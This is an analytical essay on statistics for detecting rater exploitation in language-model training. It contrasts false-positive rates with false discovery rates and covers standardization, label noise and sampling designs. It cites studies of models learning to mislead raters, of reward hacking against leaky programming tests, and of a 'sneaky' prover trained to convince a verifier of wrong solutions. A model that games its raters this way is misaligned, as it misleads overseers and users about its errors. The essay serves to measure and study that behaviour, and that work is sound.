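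Other evidence in the study makes it unlikely that this is the whole explanation. The weak rater's scores rose sharply while the panel's scores levelled off. If accuracy doesn't change, approval can rise only because raters approve more of the correct work or more of the wrong work. This rater had little correct work left to approve, because before training it wrongly rejected only 6.8% of all the medical criteria it judged. Between steps 200 and 450, the trained model also lost a quarter of its gain on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore have a good case for exploitation, but it rests more on the diverging scores than on the rate they named after exploitation.

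### "The FDR fell, so raters are safe"

The opposite inference makes the same mistake in the other direction:

1. A smaller share of approved outputs is wrong at the later checkpoint than at the earlier one.
2. If so, raters approve no larger a share of the wrong outputs than before.
3. Rater exploitation would have made them approve a larger share.

From these premises it would follow that no exploitation took place. Premise 3 is true by definition, and premise 2 fails.

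In case 2 the model improves, but its remaining errors are more convincing. The earlier checkpoint gets 500 of its 1,000 outputs wrong, and raters approve 200 of them. The later one gets 200 wrong and raters approve 120, so *f* rises from 40% to 60%. Raters also approve 640 correct outputs, up from 400, so the FDR drops from 33.3% to 120/760, or 15.8%. The wrong-and-approved share falls from 20% to 12%, and the evaluation error rate improves slightly, from 30% to 28%. A report with only these three figures would not show that raters now approve most of the wrong outputs they see.

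At 80% accuracy, the FDR would have stayed below 33.3% even if raters had approved every wrong output (*f* = 100%). *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse (2026)* describes experiments in which training drove *f* close to that level. The automatic raters had a known flaw of accepting numerical answers within a certain distance of the right one. When the researchers narrowed the flaw so that the rater accepted errors on only one side of the right answer, *f* was lower at the start of training, but the trained models turned out worse, so a low *f* at the first checkpoint does not guarantee a good trained model either.

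People who use the later checkpoint in case 2 get fewer wrong answers among the approved ones, and it is fair to call the checkpoint "safe" if the word means only that. But the improvement comes from the model, while the raters now approve a larger share of its wrong answers. If the model again got half its answers wrong on harder questions, the raters would approve more errors than they did before the training.

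*f* may also rise without rater exploitation. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models answered questions and judged one another's answers. As the answering models became stronger, the judging models rejected far fewer of the wrong answers and approved only slightly more of the correct ones. This is the pattern of case 2, even though nobody had trained the answering models to please those raters.

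The three rates can even move in three different ways. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky (2026)* studies models trained against programming tests that let some wrong programs pass. The models improved during training, while the amount of wrong code that earned a reward stayed flat. Suppose this wrong-and-approved share stays at 5% of all outputs, the tests pass every correct program, and accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. Since only half as many programs are wrong, *f* doubles from 12.5% to 25%. The FDR falls from 7.7% to 5.9%. An author could truthfully write that errors got past the tests as often as before, twice as often, or less often, depending on the rate used.

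### Different rates for the two checkpoints

In cases 1, 2 and 5, the report gives the same rate for both checkpoints. In case 3, the two checkpoints are identical, with 80% accuracy, and the raters behave the same way for both. But the report gives the FDR for the earlier checkpoint and *f* for the later one, perhaps because the numbers come from different scripts or from an older paper. The "false-positive rate" seems to jump from 11.1% to 40%, only because the denominator changes from the 720 approved outputs to the 200 wrong ones.

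Case 4 uses the checkpoints of case 2 but makes the opposite mistake. The author quotes *f* for the first checkpoint and the FDR for the second, so the rate seems to fall from 40% to 15.8%, although *f* rose from 40% to 60%. Quoting the FDR first and *f* second would instead show a rise from 33.3% to 60%, an increase of almost 27 percentage points when the real increase in *f* is 20.

This kind of mix-up is easiest to make when one paper quotes a figure from another. Mahmoud and colleagues present a table of "false-positive and false-negative rates" for several model raters. The table gives the weak medical rater 10.3% false positives, 6.8% false negatives and 82.9% agreement with the panel. Each rater's three figures add up to 100%, to within a rounding error of 0.1 points, so the denominator must be all verdicts. The 10.3% is therefore a wrong-and-approved share. If the panel rejected half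 of the criteria, *f* would be 20.6%.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty raters in training, define the false-positive rate in the usual way, as a share of the wrong responses. They later cite the same medical rater as having "10.3% false positives", without noting that the denominator is different. A reader who took that figure as the starting value of *f* and measured 20.6% at a later checkpoint would conclude that the rate had doubled, even if the rater had not changed.

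Sometimes a little arithmetic can recover a missing denominator. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, track an "overclaim fraction", the fraction of criteria that the training rater marks as satisfied and a stronger rater rejects. The fraction could be of all criteria or only of those marked as satisfied. In one of their science runs, late in training, answers satisfied 50.4% of the rubric according to the stronger rater and 87.6% according to the training rater. The overclaim fraction was 37.3%. If it were an FDR, the wrongly credited criteria would be 37.3% of 87.6%, or about 33% of the total, too few to explain a gap of 37.2 percentage points. So it is a share of all criteria. (The calculation treats criteria as equally important, although the scores are weighted.)

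Yang and colleagues tested a remedy that leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step. In the science runs, dropping about half of the criteria cut the overclaim fraction from 37.3% to 29.5%, a reduction of about a fifth. But the answers also improved, to 57.4% according to the stronger rater, so there were fewer unsatisfied criteria to overclaim. Dividing the overclaim fraction by the unsatisfied share gives an *f* of about 75% without the remedy and 69% with it, a reduction of only 8%. The remedy probably made the rater harder to exploit, but most of the drop in the overclaim fraction came from better answers.

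### Splitting a change in the FDR into its parts

Authors who know *a*, *f* and *h* at both checkpoints can work out exactly how much each of them contributed to a change in the FDR. The odds of a wrong approval are the product of (1 − *a*)/*a* and *f*/*h*, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log[FDR/(1 − FDR)] = log[(1 − *a*)/*a*] + log *f* − log *h*

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the FDR. Subtracting the equation for the earlier checkpoint from the equation for the later one, with Δ for "change in", gives

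Δ log-odds of FDR = Δ log[(1 − *a*)/*a*] + Δ log *f* − Δ log *h*

With natural logarithms, the three cases that quote the FDR twice come out as follows.

| Case | From accuracy | From *f* | From *h* | Total change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.386 | 0 | 0 | +1.386 |
| 2 | −1.386 | +0.405 | 0 | −0.981 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | +0.470 | +0.470 |

In case 2, the number of wrong outputs per correct one falls from 1 to 0.25, a log change of −1.386. The false-positive rate grows by a factor of 1.5, a log change of +0.405. The sum, −0.981, means that the odds of an approved output being wrong are multiplied by 0.375. They fall from 0.5 to 0.1875, and the FDR falls from 33.3% to 15.8%. The FDR hides the warning sign, which is the rise in the false-positive rate, because the gain in accuracy has a larger effect.

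The sum also explains why the FDR is so insensitive to exploitation in a model that is improving quickly. Since *f* cannot exceed 100%, a rise from 40% can add at most 0.916 to the log-odds. The accuracy term, however, falls without bound as accuracy approaches 100%, so it can outweigh any rise in *f*.

The changes reported in cases 3 and 4 can't be decomposed this way, because each is a difference between two unlike quantities. The method also fails if raters approve no wrong outputs at one of the checkpoints, since zero has no logarithm. If they approve only a few, the terms are defined but unreliable.

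A reader needs both error rates for this calculation. Gupta and Joshi recommend that studies report either the false-positive and false-negative rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, or the single figure *h* − *f* (Youden's J). Youden's J alone is not enough to detect exploitation. In case 2 it falls from 40 to 20 percentage points because raters approve more wrong outputs, but it would fall by the same amount if *f* stayed at 40% and raters approved 60% of correct outputs instead of 80%.

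### Recomputing the FDR at one accuracy

The usual way to make FDRs comparable across checkpoints without logarithms is to standardize them, which means recomputing each one as if every checkpoint had the same accuracy. At a reference accuracy of 50%, the formula reduces to *f*/(*f* + *h*). In Case 1, the standardized FDR is 33.3% at both checkpoints. In Case 2, it rises from 33.3% to 42.9% (0.6/1.4), although the raw FDR fell.

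One can make the same adjustment with counts. *Master your Metrics with Calibration (2019)* proposes this for precision, so that researchers can compare results from periods with different class proportions. The method multiplies the false positives by a weight that restores the reference mix. At the later checkpoint of case 2, correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by four to one. A reference of 50% requires equal numbers, so each wrong output counts four times. The 120 wrong approvals become 480, and 480/(480 + 640) is again 42.9%. *Steering LLMs? (2026)*, a paper on controlling language models, applies the same correction to the F1 score, which combines precision with recall (here, the true-approval rate).

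An obvious objection is that the reference accuracy is arbitrary. Nothing about case 2 singles out 50%, and an author could shop around for a value that makes the result look good. Medicine has had this discussion already. *Accuracy and predictive values in clinical decision-making (1995)* urged authors to standardize the predictive values they publish. Heston (2014), in *Standardized Predictive Values*, suggested a disease prevalence of 50%, on the grounds that doctors mostly test patients whose diagnosis is unclear, and thought it more useful still to give results for 25%, 50% and 75%. His reason for 50% does not carry over to checkpoints, but his advice to show several values does. For case 2 they are:

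| Reference accuracy | FDR, earlier checkpoint | FDR, later checkpoint | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60.0% | 69.2% | 9.2 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| 75% | 14.3% | 20.0% | 5.7 |

The FDR rises in every row, and it would rise at any reference accuracy between 0% and 100%. Once the checkpoints share an accuracy, the FDR can differ between them only through *f*/*h*, which here grows by a factor of 1.5. The choice of reference accuracy therefore doesn't affect the direction of a standardized change or the ratio of the odds.

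The size of the difference in FDR, in percentage points, depends on the reference accuracy. At a reference accuracy of 99%, the same two checkpoints would have FDRs of 0.5% and 0.8%, which few readers would find alarming. An author can address this by justifying the choice of reference and reporting results at other values. *Advancing diagnostic equity through artificial intelligence chest radiograph screening for osteoporosis in Asian populations* standardized its predictive values to a prevalence of 25% for women and 7% for men, based on community data from East Asia, then repeated the calculation for ranges of 20–35% and 5–10%. For a language model, the natural reference is the accuracy that developers expect on users' questions.

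Standardization removes only the effect of accuracy. In case 5, where accuracy never changed, the standardized FDR rises from 33.3% to 44.4%, just as the raw one does, and you have to look at *h* to see that raters are no more lenient towards errors. Standardization also assumes that *f* and *h* would stay the same at the reference accuracy. *Analysis of Predictive Values Based on Individual Risk Factors in Multi-Modality Trials* describes how this can go wrong in medicine, where a patient's weight may affect both the risk of disease and the quality of the scan. A similar problem arises if the questions that are hard for a model are also hard for raters to check.

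### How much of a rise in approval comes from accuracy

Some reports give only the rise in approval, without error rates. In case 2 the approval rate rises from 60% to 76%, partly because the model gives more correct answers and partly because raters approve a larger share of the wrong ones.

Multiplying each change by its average effect per point over the two checkpoints separates the contributions of accuracy and *f*. An extra percentage point of accuracy adds *h* − *f* percentage points of approval, which is 0.4 at the earlier checkpoint and 0.2 at the later one. The average is 0.3, so the 30-point gain in accuracy accounts for 9 points of approval. An extra point of *f* raises approval only on wrong outputs, which make up 50% of outputs at the earlier checkpoint and 20% at the later one, or 35% on average. The 20-point rise in *f* therefore accounts for 7 points, bringing the total to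 16. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa introduced this kind of decomposition in 1955. If *h* had also changed, there would be a third term equal to the change in *h* times the average accuracy.

Midpoint weights average the results of two possible orders of change. If accuracy had risen first, while *f* was still 40%, it would have added 12 points of approval, and the later rise in *f* would have added 4. If *f* had risen first, it would have added 10 points and accuracy 6. Averaging is reasonable when both changes happen gradually during the same training. Although the rise in *f* accounts for 7 points of approval, wrong approvals still fell from 20% to 12% of all outputs. They would have fallen to 8% if *f* had stayed at 40%.

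Comparing the rise in approval directly with the rise in accuracy works when accuracy hardly changes, since raters who judge as before would then hardly change their approval either. Wen and colleagues list an increase in approval out of proportion to the improvement in correctness as one sign that a model has learned to mislead. But the comparison can hide exploitation when accuracy changes a lot. In case 2, approval rose by 16 points and accuracy by 30, so approval seems to have lagged behind. With raters who approve 80% of correct outputs and 40% of wrong ones, however, a 30-point gain in accuracy should raise approval by only 12 points, which leaves 4 points that accuracy doesn't explain.

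### Percentage points and relative change

An author's wording can also make a rise look bigger or smaller than it is. When *f* goes from 40% to 60%, it rises by 20 percentage points, or by 50% in relative terms. But "the false-positive rate increased by 20%" could mean a rise from 40% to either 60% or 48%.

This ambiguity is common in research papers. Wen and colleagues report in their abstract that a false-positive rate "increases by 24.1%". The rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, which is 24.1 percentage points but a relative increase of 59%. Someone who took the 24.1% as relative would expect a final rate of about 51%. Yang and colleagues likewise report an improvement of up to 7% for a score that rose from 50.4% to 57.4%, a relative increase of 14%. In both papers, readers who take the reported figure as a relative change will underestimate the effect.

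Relative change exaggerates a rise most when the starting value is small, and the FDR is small when the model is accurate. Suppose raters have *f* at 40% and *h* at 80%, and accuracy falls from 95% to 90%. The FDR rises from 2.6% to 5.3%. An author could correctly write that the share of wrong answers among approved ones had doubled, although the rise is less than 3 percentage points and the raters have not changed. In case 3, where nothing has changed, the spurious rise from 11.1% to 40% is a relative increase of 260%.

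Relative changes also depend on which outcome an author reports. If raters go from approving 40% of wrong outputs to approving 60%, their false-positive rate rises by 20 percentage points, or half, while the share of errors they catch falls by the same 20 points, from 60% to 40%, or a third.

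## When the false-positive rate also moves with accuracy

The false-positive rate, *f*, has only wrong outputs in its denominator, so adding or removing correct outputs cannot change it. However, *f* depends on both the raters and the particular set of errors they judge. If it depended on the raters alone, no change in the model could affect it, and rater exploitation would be impossible.

A weaker and more plausible claim is that if *f* rises between two checkpoints, the later checkpoint's errors are more convincing than the earlier one's. This holds under three assumptions.

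- The two checkpoints' wrong outputs answer comparable questions.
- The gold labels are sound, so the outputs they mark as wrong really are wrong.
- Raters judge both checkpoints by the same standards and with the same care.

A change in accuracy can break any of these assumptions, and then *f* moves with accuracy after all.

### Fewer errors, but harder ones

Suppose a test has 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. At both checkpoints, raters approve 20% of wrong answers to easy questions and 60% of wrong answers to hard ones. Training fixes most of the model's mistakes on easy questions and none on hard ones.

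| | Wrong on easy questions | Of these, approved | Wrong on hard questions | Of these, approved | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 50 | 10 | 50 | 30 | 40/100 = 40% |
| Later checkpoint | 10 | 2 | 50 | 30 | 32/60 = 53.3% |

Accuracy rises from 50% to 70% and *f* rises by more than 13 percentage points, though no single error becomes more convincing. The overall *f* is an average of the rates for easy and hard questions, weighted by the number of errors in each group, and only the weights change.

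The weights can also hide exploitation. Suppose the later checkpoint instead fixed hard mistakes, leaving 50 easy errors and 10 hard ones, while raters began approving 30% of the easy errors and 70% of the hard ones. They would approve 22 of 60 wrong outputs, or 36.7%. The overall *f* would fall below 40% even though it rose by 10 points in both groups.

Physicians call this problem the spectrum effect. A test's sensitivity is the share of sick people it detects, which corresponds to the share of wrong outputs that raters reject, or 1 − *f*. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) warn that a test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity where it is rarer. One reason is that sensitivity depends on how severe the cases are, as *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic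 test*, a study of stomach infections, points out. If a model's blatant errors disappear first, the errors that remain are the equivalent of mild cases.

One remedy is to report *f* separately for easy and hard questions. In the table, it is 20% for easy questions and 60% for hard ones at both checkpoints, so the apparent rise disappears. Authors who want a single figure can weight the two rates the same way at both checkpoints, much as they would standardize the FDR to one accuracy. Splitting the questions makes each estimate less precise. The later checkpoint has only 10 wrong answers to easy questions, so its 20% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

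A question that is hard to answer may have wrong answers that are easy to spot. Zhou and colleagues sorted problems into four groups by how often 15 models solved them, and the share of wrong answers that the judging models rejected showed no clear trend across the groups. Sorting questions by how hard they are to answer may therefore do little to make errors comparable. Sorting them by how hard their answers are to check would be better, but the most direct measure of that is how often raters miss the errors, which is the quantity being studied.

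Another remedy is to compare the checkpoints only on questions that both get wrong, as Wen and colleagues did in one analysis. If the later checkpoint's errors in the table are all on questions the earlier one also missed, 10 easy questions and 50 hard ones remain, and *f* is 53.3% for both checkpoints. The comparison excludes the 40 questions the model learned to answer and any it newly gets wrong, so its result applies only to mistakes that persist.

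Models can also make different kinds of error on the same question. Zhou and colleagues compared how often wrong solutions were rejected on mathematics problems that every model had got wrong at least once. One judging model, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by a stronger one, Qwen3-32B, so *f* was 32% for the weak model and 83% for the stronger one. The weaker models more often contradicted themselves or made other easily visible mistakes, while the stronger ones tended to make one early mistake and reason coherently from it.

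These were different models, not checkpoints from one training run, and the raters were models too. But if training makes a model more coherent in general, its wrong answers will probably become harder to catch, even if the training never rewarded approval. To distinguish this effect from exploitation, researchers would need another checkpoint that reached similar accuracy without training on approval, such as one trained on gold labels. If raters approved its wrong answers just as often, training on approval would be an unlikely cause.

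Researchers can also control for too much. They might match wrong outputs on length, confidence and fluency in order to compare only equally polished errors. But training on approval may have added that polish, in which case matching on it would remove part of the effect being measured. It is safer to hold the questions fixed and let the answers differ.

### When correct answers count as errors

At high accuracy, even a low error rate in the gold labels can mark about as many correct outputs wrong as there are real errors. Suppose a checkpoint gets 980 of 1,000 outputs right, and raters approve 90% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones. The gold labels mark all 20 wrong outputs as wrong, but they also mark 2% of the correct ones as wrong, which adds 19.6 outputs on average.

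A researcher who trusts these labels counts 39.6 outputs as wrong, though 19.6 of them are correct. Raters approve 4 of the 20 wrong outputs and rightly approve 17.6 of the correct ones. The measured *f* is therefore 21.6/39.6, or about 55%, when the true figure is 20%.

If *m* is the share of correct outputs that the gold labels mark as wrong, then

measured *f* = [(1 − *a*)·*f* + *a*·*m*·*h*] / [(1 − *a*) + *a*·*m*]

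This is an average of *f* and *h*, and the weight on *h* grows with accuracy. The following figures are for the same raters and the same 2% of bad labels.

| Accuracy | Real errors per 1,000 outputs | Correct outputs marked wrong | Measured *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 10 | 21.4% |
| 80% | 200 | 16 | 25.2% |
| 90% | 100 | 18 | 30.7% |
| 95% | 50 | 19 | 39.3% |
| 98% | 20 | 19.6 | 54.6% |

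A model whose accuracy improved from 50% to 98% would seem to have learned to fool its raters, even though only its number of real errors had changed. If it made no errors, every output labelled wrong would be a labelling mistake, and the measured *f* would equal *h*, or 90%.

The size of the distortion depends on how often raters approve the mislabelled outputs. The example assumes that they approve them as often as other correct outputs. If unusual correct answers tend to confuse both the raters and whoever produced the gold labels, raters will approve fewer of the mislabelled outputs and the measured *f* will rise less. Gold labels can also mark wrong outputs as correct. If raters miss the same errors, those errors are left out of the calculation and the measured *f* is too low.

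The example's 2% is invented, but labels can be much less accurate on the outputs that matter here. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, and a model is credited with solving a problem only if its code passes every test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems that one of the company's models did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of cases. The most common flaw, in 35.5% of cases, was a test that required a particular implementation. One test checked for a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name would fail.

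OpenAI chose the 138 problems because models struggled with them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. It is also not the share of correct programs that the tests reject, since a flawed test may still accept some of them. But even if the other 362 problems were all sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, would be flawed. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which leaves about 95 problems unsolved, so flawed tests could account for a large share of the remaining "errors". Some of the 82 may still have been solved, because a model can sometimes pass a flawed test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and there were signs that its training data had included material about the fixes.

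Replacing the benchmark may not solve the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

A remedy that takes less work, for a study of raters, is to recheck every output labelled "wrong", ideally without showing the checker the rater's verdict. In the example with 98% accuracy, that means rechecking about 40 of the 1,000 outputs. Rechecking only the ones that raters approved would halve the work but introduce a small bias. It would remove the 17.6 mislabelled outputs that raters approved but leave in the 2 that they rejected, so *f* would come out at 4/22, or about 18%.

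### When errors become rare

Even with identical errors and perfect labels, raters may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. Most of the evidence comes from studies of visual search, where prevalence means the share of cases that contain a target. For a rater looking for errors, prevalence is the share of outputs that are wrong, 1 − *a*.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this on breast cancer screening. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital, slowly enough that the prevalence of cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each case went to one radiologist. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, where the prevalence was 50%.

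The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader. If we treat a cancer as a wrong output and a normal report as approval, *f* was 12% at 50% accuracy and 30% at about 99% accuracy.

The comparison is weakened by the fact that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. That is plausible, but it does not rule out other differences, such as interruptions or workload. Laboratory experiments make prevalence a more convincing explanation. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, an earlier experiment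 by Wolfe and colleagues found that misses rose from 7% to 30% when prevalence fell from 50% to 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists similar findings for airport screeners and for drivers watching for hazards, and describes the effect as hard to reduce.

Psychologists disagree about the cause. Evans and colleagues favour the explanation that people who seldom see a target demand stronger evidence before they report one. This should also reduce false alarms, which were lower in the clinic (20% against 27%), although the difference was not statistically significant. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets at a prevalence of 10% or 50%, and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention.

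If raters' standards relax, they should approve more correct outputs as well as more wrong ones, so *h* should rise along with *f*. Relaxed standards are a weaker explanation when *f* rises alone. This check is far from conclusive, because a better model may also write correct answers that are easier to approve.

Using several raters per output may not help, because a majority vote removes mistakes that only a minority of raters make but reinforces those that most raters make. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more.

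None of these people were checking a language model's answers. There seems to be no published experiment that shows people the same wrong outputs among many errors and among few, and compares how often they approve them. The nearest human evidence is *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua's field experiment with 181 professional recruiters. Each judged 44 job applications. Some recruiters had advice from an AI system that was right about 85% of the time, and others from one that was right about 75% of the time. They knew which accuracy to expect. Those with the better system put in less effort and judged the applicants less accurately. This fits the idea that people check a more accurate system less carefully. But Dell'Acqua measured how often the final decisions were correct, which does not show how often recruiters accepted bad advice.

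*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tests this more directly, with a model as the rater. The model checked 40 short financial briefs, each with nine figures, against company filings. Twelve of the briefs (30%) contained a wrong figure. When the model was told the true error rate, it caught every wrong figure. When its instructions put the error rate at 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief and approved 9 of the 12 wrong briefs. The wrong-and-approved share was therefore 22.5% of all 40 briefs, while *f* rose from 0% to 75%.

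The drafts were the same in both conditions, so the result depended on what the rater believed about accuracy. The rater's instructions set a penalty for each lookup and each missed error, and it behaved as those penalties implied. As Lijo notes, the experiment is not evidence about people or about how rare targets affect human search.

Lijo also has a theoretical argument that careful raters should behave somewhat like this. Suppose checking takes time, and the chance of still having missed an error shrinks exponentially as checking goes on. A rater who weighs that time against the cost of missed errors will check less as errors become rarer. In Lijo's model, the result is that the wrong-and-approved share stays constant at some threshold *t* as long as checking is worthwhile. Dividing by the share of wrong outputs gives

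*f* = *t*/(1 − *a*)

With Lijo's illustrative costs, *t* is about 0.85%, so *f* is about 8.5% at 90% accuracy and about 42% at 98%. Once fewer than 0.85% of outputs are wrong, checking is no longer worthwhile, and *f* is 100%. The rater in the experiment nearly always checked either everything or nothing, so it did not follow this smooth curve. But the model shows that *f* can rise steeply with accuracy even if raters are neither careless nor biased and errors become no more convincing.

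Researchers can keep this from distorting a comparison by shuffling the two checkpoints' outputs into one queue, without showing raters which checkpoint produced each output. Raters then see one overall error rate and have no reason to check one checkpoint less carefully, unless they can recognise its style. But a mixed queue is less realistic than ordinary use. If the earlier checkpoint is right half the time and the later one 98% of the time, about a quarter of the outputs in an evenly mixed queue are wrong. People who use only the later checkpoint will see far fewer errors and may be less watchful than the study suggests.

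### How far the contrast with the FDR survives

Accuracy is part of the formula for the FDR, so the FDR depends on it even when *f* is constant. The false-positive rate *f* changes with accuracy only if the mix of errors, the labels or the raters' behaviour also changes. None of these changes has to happen, and their size has to be measured.

In the mammography study, *f* rose from 12% in the laboratory to 30% in the clinic, a factor of 2.5. With the study's error rates, the share of normal reports that miss a cancer, which is the counterpart of the FDR, would be about 14% at a prevalence of 50% and about 0.4% at a prevalence of 1%, a fall by a factor of 37. Even this strong effect on the raters is small next to the effect of having so few cancers to miss.

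Gold-label errors are the exception, because they can badly distort *f* at the accuracies that good models now reach. In the example with 98% accuracy, they raise the measured *f* by about 35 percentage points and the measured FDR by only about 2, from 0.5% to 2.4%. But the FDR grows more than fivefold and *f* less than threefold, so switching to the FDR does not avoid the problem. The FDR also changes when harder questions or less watchful raters change *f*.

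## Which rate a study's sample of outputs can estimate

The calculations so far used counts for all four cells of the table. Many studies lack some of these counts because gold labels are expensive or because the researchers selected outputs by correctness. The rates a study can estimate depend on which outputs raters saw and which of those have gold labels. This is also true of the study by Wen and colleagues.

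The examples below use the 1,000 outputs from the first table. Raters approve 400 of the 500 correct outputs and 200 of the 500 wrong ones (*f* = 40%, *h* = 80%, FDR = 33.3%).

### Four ways to choose the outputs

In the most informative design, researchers take a random sample of a checkpoint's outputs and give every one a gold label. This fills all four cells, so they can calculate *f*, *h*, the FDR and accuracy. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small set of outputs labelled this way to estimate the share of correct outputs that a model acting as rater approves and the share of wrong outputs that it approves. The drawback is the cost of the labels, most of which go to correct outputs if the checkpoint is accurate.

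A cheaper design gives gold labels only to the outputs that raters approved. A company might do this if it audits only the work it has accepted. In the example, it would check 600 outputs and find 200 of them wrong, which gives the correct FDR of 33.3%. To calculate *f*, it would also need to know how many of the 400 rejected outputs were wrong. If all of them were, *f* is 200/600, or 33.3%. If none were, raters approved every wrong output and *f* is 100%. (The lower bound equals the FDR here only because raters happened to reject as many outputs as they rightly approved.)

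If raters approved *W* wrong outputs and rejected *R* outputs, *f* lies between *W*/(*W* + *R*) and 100%. The upper bound is 100% because the rejected outputs might all have been correct. The range is narrow only when raters reject very few outputs.

These bounds can fail to reveal rater exploitation. In case 2 from the comparison of checkpoints, training starts from the example's figures and raises *f* to 60% while accuracy improves to 80%. At the later checkpoint, raters approve 120 wrong outputs and reject 240 outputs in all, so the lower bound is 120/360, which is again 33.3%. An audit of approved outputs would therefore give the same range for *f* at both checkpoints.

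Gold labels for a small sample of the rejected outputs are enough to estimate *f* fairly well. Suppose the company in the example checks a random 40 of the 400 rejected outputs and finds 30 of them wrong. Scaling up gives about 300 wrong outputs among the 400, so *f* is about 200/500, or 40%. Allowing for sampling error, the plausible range for *f* shrinks from 33–100% to about 37–46%. A reliable accuracy figure for the same outputs would work equally well, because it gives the total number of wrong outputs.

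Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, use the reverse of this design. Their rater is a program that compares a model's mathematical answers with an answer key. During training, they send a random sample of the answers it rejects to a small language model to be rechecked, and scale up the number that the small model accepts. They treat every answer the program approved as correct, which is reasonable for a strict program that seldom approves a wrong answer. For the raters in the example, however, this method would count all 600 approved outputs as correct. With the 100 correct outputs they rejected, the estimated share of correct outputs rejected would be 100/700, or 14.3%, instead of 20%.

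Some researchers show raters only wrong outputs. In the example, raters would see the 500 wrong outputs and approve 200, so *f* is 40%. Because there are no correct outputs to approve, the FDR is 100% whatever the raters do, and the study can't estimate *h*. Researchers therefore can't tell raters who are good at finding errors from raters who reject almost everything. Raters may also notice that every output is wrong and become more suspicious than they would be in ordinary use.

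The fourth design uses equal numbers of correct and wrong outputs. It estimates *f* and *h* directly, since each rate depends on only one kind of output. But the sample's FDR is the FDR at 50% accuracy. Suppose the raters in the example judge a balanced sample from a checkpoint whose real accuracy is 80%. The sample's FDR is 33.3%, while the FDR among all the checkpoint's outputs is 11.1%.

Researchers can correct the raw figure with the same kind of weighting they use to standardize FDRs, except that here they weight the sample to match the checkpoint's real accuracy. Each correct output gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 (the real share of correct outputs divided by their share of the sample), and each wrong output gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The 400 approved correct outputs then count as 640 and the 200 approved wrong ones as 80, so the corrected FDR is 80/720, or 11.1%. Researchers can't calculate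 the real accuracy from the balanced sample, so they have to record it before they balance the outputs.

Weighting also makes some estimates less precise. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a paper on weighted samples in content moderation, suggests reporting an effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted items that would give the same precision. The usual formula divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of their squares. With weights of 1.6 and 0.4, 1,000 outputs have an effective sample size of about 735. This reduction applies to figures that combine both groups, such as the approval rate, but not to the estimate of *f*, because all the wrong outputs have the same weight.

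| Outputs in the study | *f* | *h* | FDR at the model's real accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, all with gold labels | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Random, gold labels for approved outputs only | Within bounds | Within bounds | Yes |
| Wrong outputs only | Yes | No | No (always 100% in the sample) |
| Equal numbers of correct and wrong outputs | Yes | Yes | After reweighting |

### Prover-verifier games

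*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, used a balanced sample to follow human raters across several rounds of model training. Kirchner and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family, the "prover", to solve grade-school mathematics problems. A much smaller model, the "verifier", scored how convincing each solution was. The prover earned reward for convincing correct solutions when instructed to be "helpful", and for convincing wrong ones when instructed to be "sneaky". Before each new round, they trained the verifier afresh on a mix that included solutions from earlier rounds. They hoped that solutions a small model could check would also be easier for people to check.

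In the main human study, 75 contractors had 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. They did not learn whether their verdicts were right. The solutions came from the helpful prover at the end of each training round, the prover before those rounds, and a comparison model trained only to get the right answer. Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 ratings and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

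For each problem, the study included up to one correct and one wrong solution from each prover, and each contractor saw a balanced mix of solutions from each checkpoint. The study could therefore have estimated both *f* and *h*. The published results instead give the raters' accuracy, the share of solutions they judged correctly. Accuracy rose over the rounds for the helpful prover and fell for the model trained only on correctness.

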